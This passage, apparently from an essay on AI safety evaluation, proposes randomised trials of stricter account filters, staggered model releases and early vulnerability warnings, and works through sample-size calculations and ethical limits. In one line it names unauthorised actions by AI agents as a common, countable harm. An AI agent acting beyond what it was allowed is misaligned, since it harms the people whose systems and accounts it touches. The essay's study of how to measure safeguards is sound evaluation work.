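The comparison with engineering also supports AI evaluators less than it seems to. Bridge designers rely on physical laws and repeated measurements of material strength. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which fail often enough for those rates to be measured. Bengio and colleagues note that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will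 avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Even after certifying an aircraft, aviation authorities continue to track outcomes by investigating crashes and near misses.

### Measuring the harms that are common

Like the nuclear engineers, evaluators can measure smaller failures. Fraud, ransomware, stolen accounts and unauthorised actions by AI agents are frequent enough to count. If a developer's vetting of users doesn't reduce ordinary break-ins, it would be unwise to assume it will stop a disaster.

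Success against common harms is weaker evidence about rare ones. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), researchers asked 92 aircraft passengers to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, and randomised the 23 who agreed. These volunteers jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, so the parachutes made no difference. A trial that is safe enough to run may similarly exclude the people or situations for which a safeguard matters most. For example, a filter that stops petty criminals may fail against a state. If it makes no difference to petty criminals because they have other tools, it might still stop someone who needs rare expertise.

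Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may mean adopting measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. This is a real problem when a decision has to be all or nothing, but many safeguards reach people gradually, so a government can gather evidence while it introduces them. If a safeguard can cover only half of the hospitals this year, choosing those hospitals by lottery creates a control group without delaying the rollout.

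For the gravest dangers, developers can apply a safeguard to everyone and give up the comparison. The parachute argument justifies acting on judgement in this way before there is evidence, and the judgement may well be right. But developers should then describe the benefit as a judgement rather than claim afterwards that the safeguard worked.

### When prevention is not the aim

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* lists several other purposes that evaluations can serve. They help researchers understand how capabilities develop and help governments anticipate which jobs AI may soon automate. They also give people with different views shared facts to argue about, which can build support for rules. An evaluation might therefore be worth running even if the developer would have installed the same filters without it. Similarly, some people want to know whether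 they carry the gene for an incurable disease so that they can plan their lives.

Preventing attacks would be the wrong standard for such an evaluation, but researchers could still check its effects. If it is meant to inform a government, they could ask officials, before and after they read the results, what they would decide and what they expect to happen, and later compare those expectations with events. Counting briefings would measure success no better than counting the capabilities found, because a government that learns more may still decide badly.

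### Randomising accounts and releases

The study designs in the rest of this section are proposals with invented numbers, not published protocols.

A developer could randomly assign new accounts to its usual filters or to stricter ones. Everyone would get at least the protection the developer already considers adequate. The trial could easily measure how often the stricter filters block legitimate users and whether those users still finish their work, which would quantify the harm from false alarms.

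Measuring prevented attacks this way would be much harder. Suppose ten in every million accounts lead to an attack that investigators can trace, and stricter filters cut this to eight. To detect the difference, a trial would need about 70 million accounts, with about 630 attacks among them. A trial that large isn't impossible, since Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. But an attacker can open several accounts. If someone opens five, the chance that all five get the stricter filters is only one in 32, so the trial would underestimate what those filters could do if everyone had them. Assigning the same filters to a whole organisation, or to all accounts that share a payment method, would help.

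Researchers could also study staggered releases. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased product launches an underused opportunity, because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once. If server capacity, or preferably a lottery, determines who gets access first, researchers can compare early users with later ones. This works best for defensive uses of AI, because a hospital that uses a model to find flaws in its own systems mainly protects itself, whereas an attacker with early access in one country can attack victims in another.

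Such a trial would need many participants. Take Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations as an example, and suppose a lottery had chosen them from 300 applicants. If 10% of those not chosen suffered a serious intrusion within a year, the trial could reliably detect a fall to about 2% among those chosen, but detecting a fall to 5% would take about 430 organisations in each group. Several developers could pool their waiting lists to reach that number.

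### A trial of early warnings

AI models find software flaws faster than people can check and report them, so many maintainers have to wait to hear about flaws in their software. Researchers could randomly choose which maintainers to tell first, then count how many flaws attackers exploit in each group.

Researchers have already randomised warnings like these, though they measured a different outcome, whether operators fixed the problem. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, found 1,359 operators of German websites that were accidentally exposing information, such as details of their software or whole databases. They warned some by email and others by letter, and left a control group of 304 unwarned for a month. The repair rate was up to 25 percentage points higher with letters than with emails, while describing a possible attack sometimes made operators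 less likely to act. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) reports that earlier experiments usually found more repairs among those warned.

A repair is a surrogate endpoint for preventing attacks. Attackers might never have used the flaw, and a published repair can show them how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. Early warnings may therefore not reduce attacks, so a trial would be worth running.

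Suppose attackers exploit 1.4% of unrepaired flaws within a year, at an even rate. (This is the ratio of exploited to published flaws in early 2026, so it may be too high for flaws that nobody has published.) Half of the maintainers repair a flaw as soon as they hear about it, and the rest never do. The early group hears immediately and the control group after three months. Ignoring for now any attacks that the repairs themselves make easier, the yearly risks are:

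- Early group: 1.4% × ½ = 0.70%
- Control group: 1.4% × (¼ + ¾ × ½) = 0.875%

Early warning therefore reduces exploitation by 20%. By the same formula as for the imaginary trial of whole worlds, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of flaws needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.00875 × 0.99125 + 0.007 × 0.993) ÷ (0.00875 − 0.007)², or about 40,000

Flaws in the same program aren't independent, so the researchers should randomise maintainers instead of individual flaws. If each maintainer has ten flaws in the trial and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, the trial needs 45% more flaws. The table shows how the required number changes with riskier flaws or a longer wait.

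| Yearly risk for an unrepaired flaw | Control group waits | Flaws per group if independent | Flaws per group with ten per maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 3 months | 40,000 | 58,000 |
| 1.4% | 6 months | 11,100 | 16,100 |
| 5% | 3 months | 11,000 | 15,900 |
| 5% | 6 months | 3,000 | 4,400 |

Researchers could find enough flaws even for the first row, since Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 in about four months. But reporting 58,000 of them at once would overwhelm the maintainers, so a real trial would probably have to concentrate on riskier flaws.

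Stopping the count when the control group gets its warning, after three months, would make early warnings look worse than they are. Attacks prompted by a published repair would start during those months in the early group and only afterwards in the control group. Following both groups for a full year reduces this bias, though some of the control group's later attacks would still fall outside the year. The shorter count would need fewer flaws, only about 13,400 independent ones per group for the first row, because the two groups differ most during those three months.

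The researchers would also need to detect exploitation equally well in both groups. Once a maintainer publishes a repair, security companies know what to look for, so they would notice more attacks in the early group. The researchers could run decoy servers with every flaw in the trial, store the traffic, and search all of it at the end with the same methods. The people searching should not know which group each flaw belonged to. As in a screening trial, the main analysis should count every maintainer the researchers tried to warn, including those who never opened the message.

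### Ethical limits

The studies in the table that need the fewest flaws are the hardest to defend, because they leave the most dangerous flaws unreported for longest. A lottery is fair only while there are more flaws than people can check and report, and researchers who could warn everyone today should do that instead.

The trial should exclude any flaw that attackers already use or that could injure people, for example in medical equipment or a power station, and researchers should tell the maintainers about it immediately. If attackers start using a flaw from the control group, the researchers should warn its maintainer the same day and still count the attack in the results. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

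*Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers let participants opt out, explain the experiment to everyone afterwards, and tell the control group about the flaws in its systems. It also recommends legal advice, since in Germany even logging into somebody's system with the manufacturer's default password can be a crime. Participants may find out about one another through social media or a shared service provider, and a warned maintainer who alerts an unwarned one will shrink the difference between the groups.

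These rules don't protect everyone affected. The people who use the software bear much of the risk from a delay, and they can't all consent. The best justification for the trial is that most of them would have faced the same delay without it, and that a public result could shorten the delay for others. That justification fails if the researchers lengthen the queue to get a larger control group.

### What the trial would leave untested

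If early warnings reduced exploitation, the trial would support paying for more people to check and report flaws, but it would not show that restricting Claude Mythos Preview, or any other model, had prevented attacks. Both groups would face attackers with access to the same models.

Attackers who can no longer use one flaw may also switch to another, perhaps one in the control group. The trial would then exaggerate the benefit, as in the hospital example. Researchers could test for this by warning most maintainers of one type of software and few of another, then comparing total break-ins among users of each. A count of exploited flaws also gives the same weight to a flaw that hurts one company and one that hurts ten thousand, so researchers would need victims' reports or insurance claims to estimate losses.

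The trial would not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Software flaws can be studied this way because maintainers can repair them and decoy servers can record attacks that exploit them. There is no equivalent maintainer or decoy for a biology filter, and only the company that runs the filter can see attempts to get past it.
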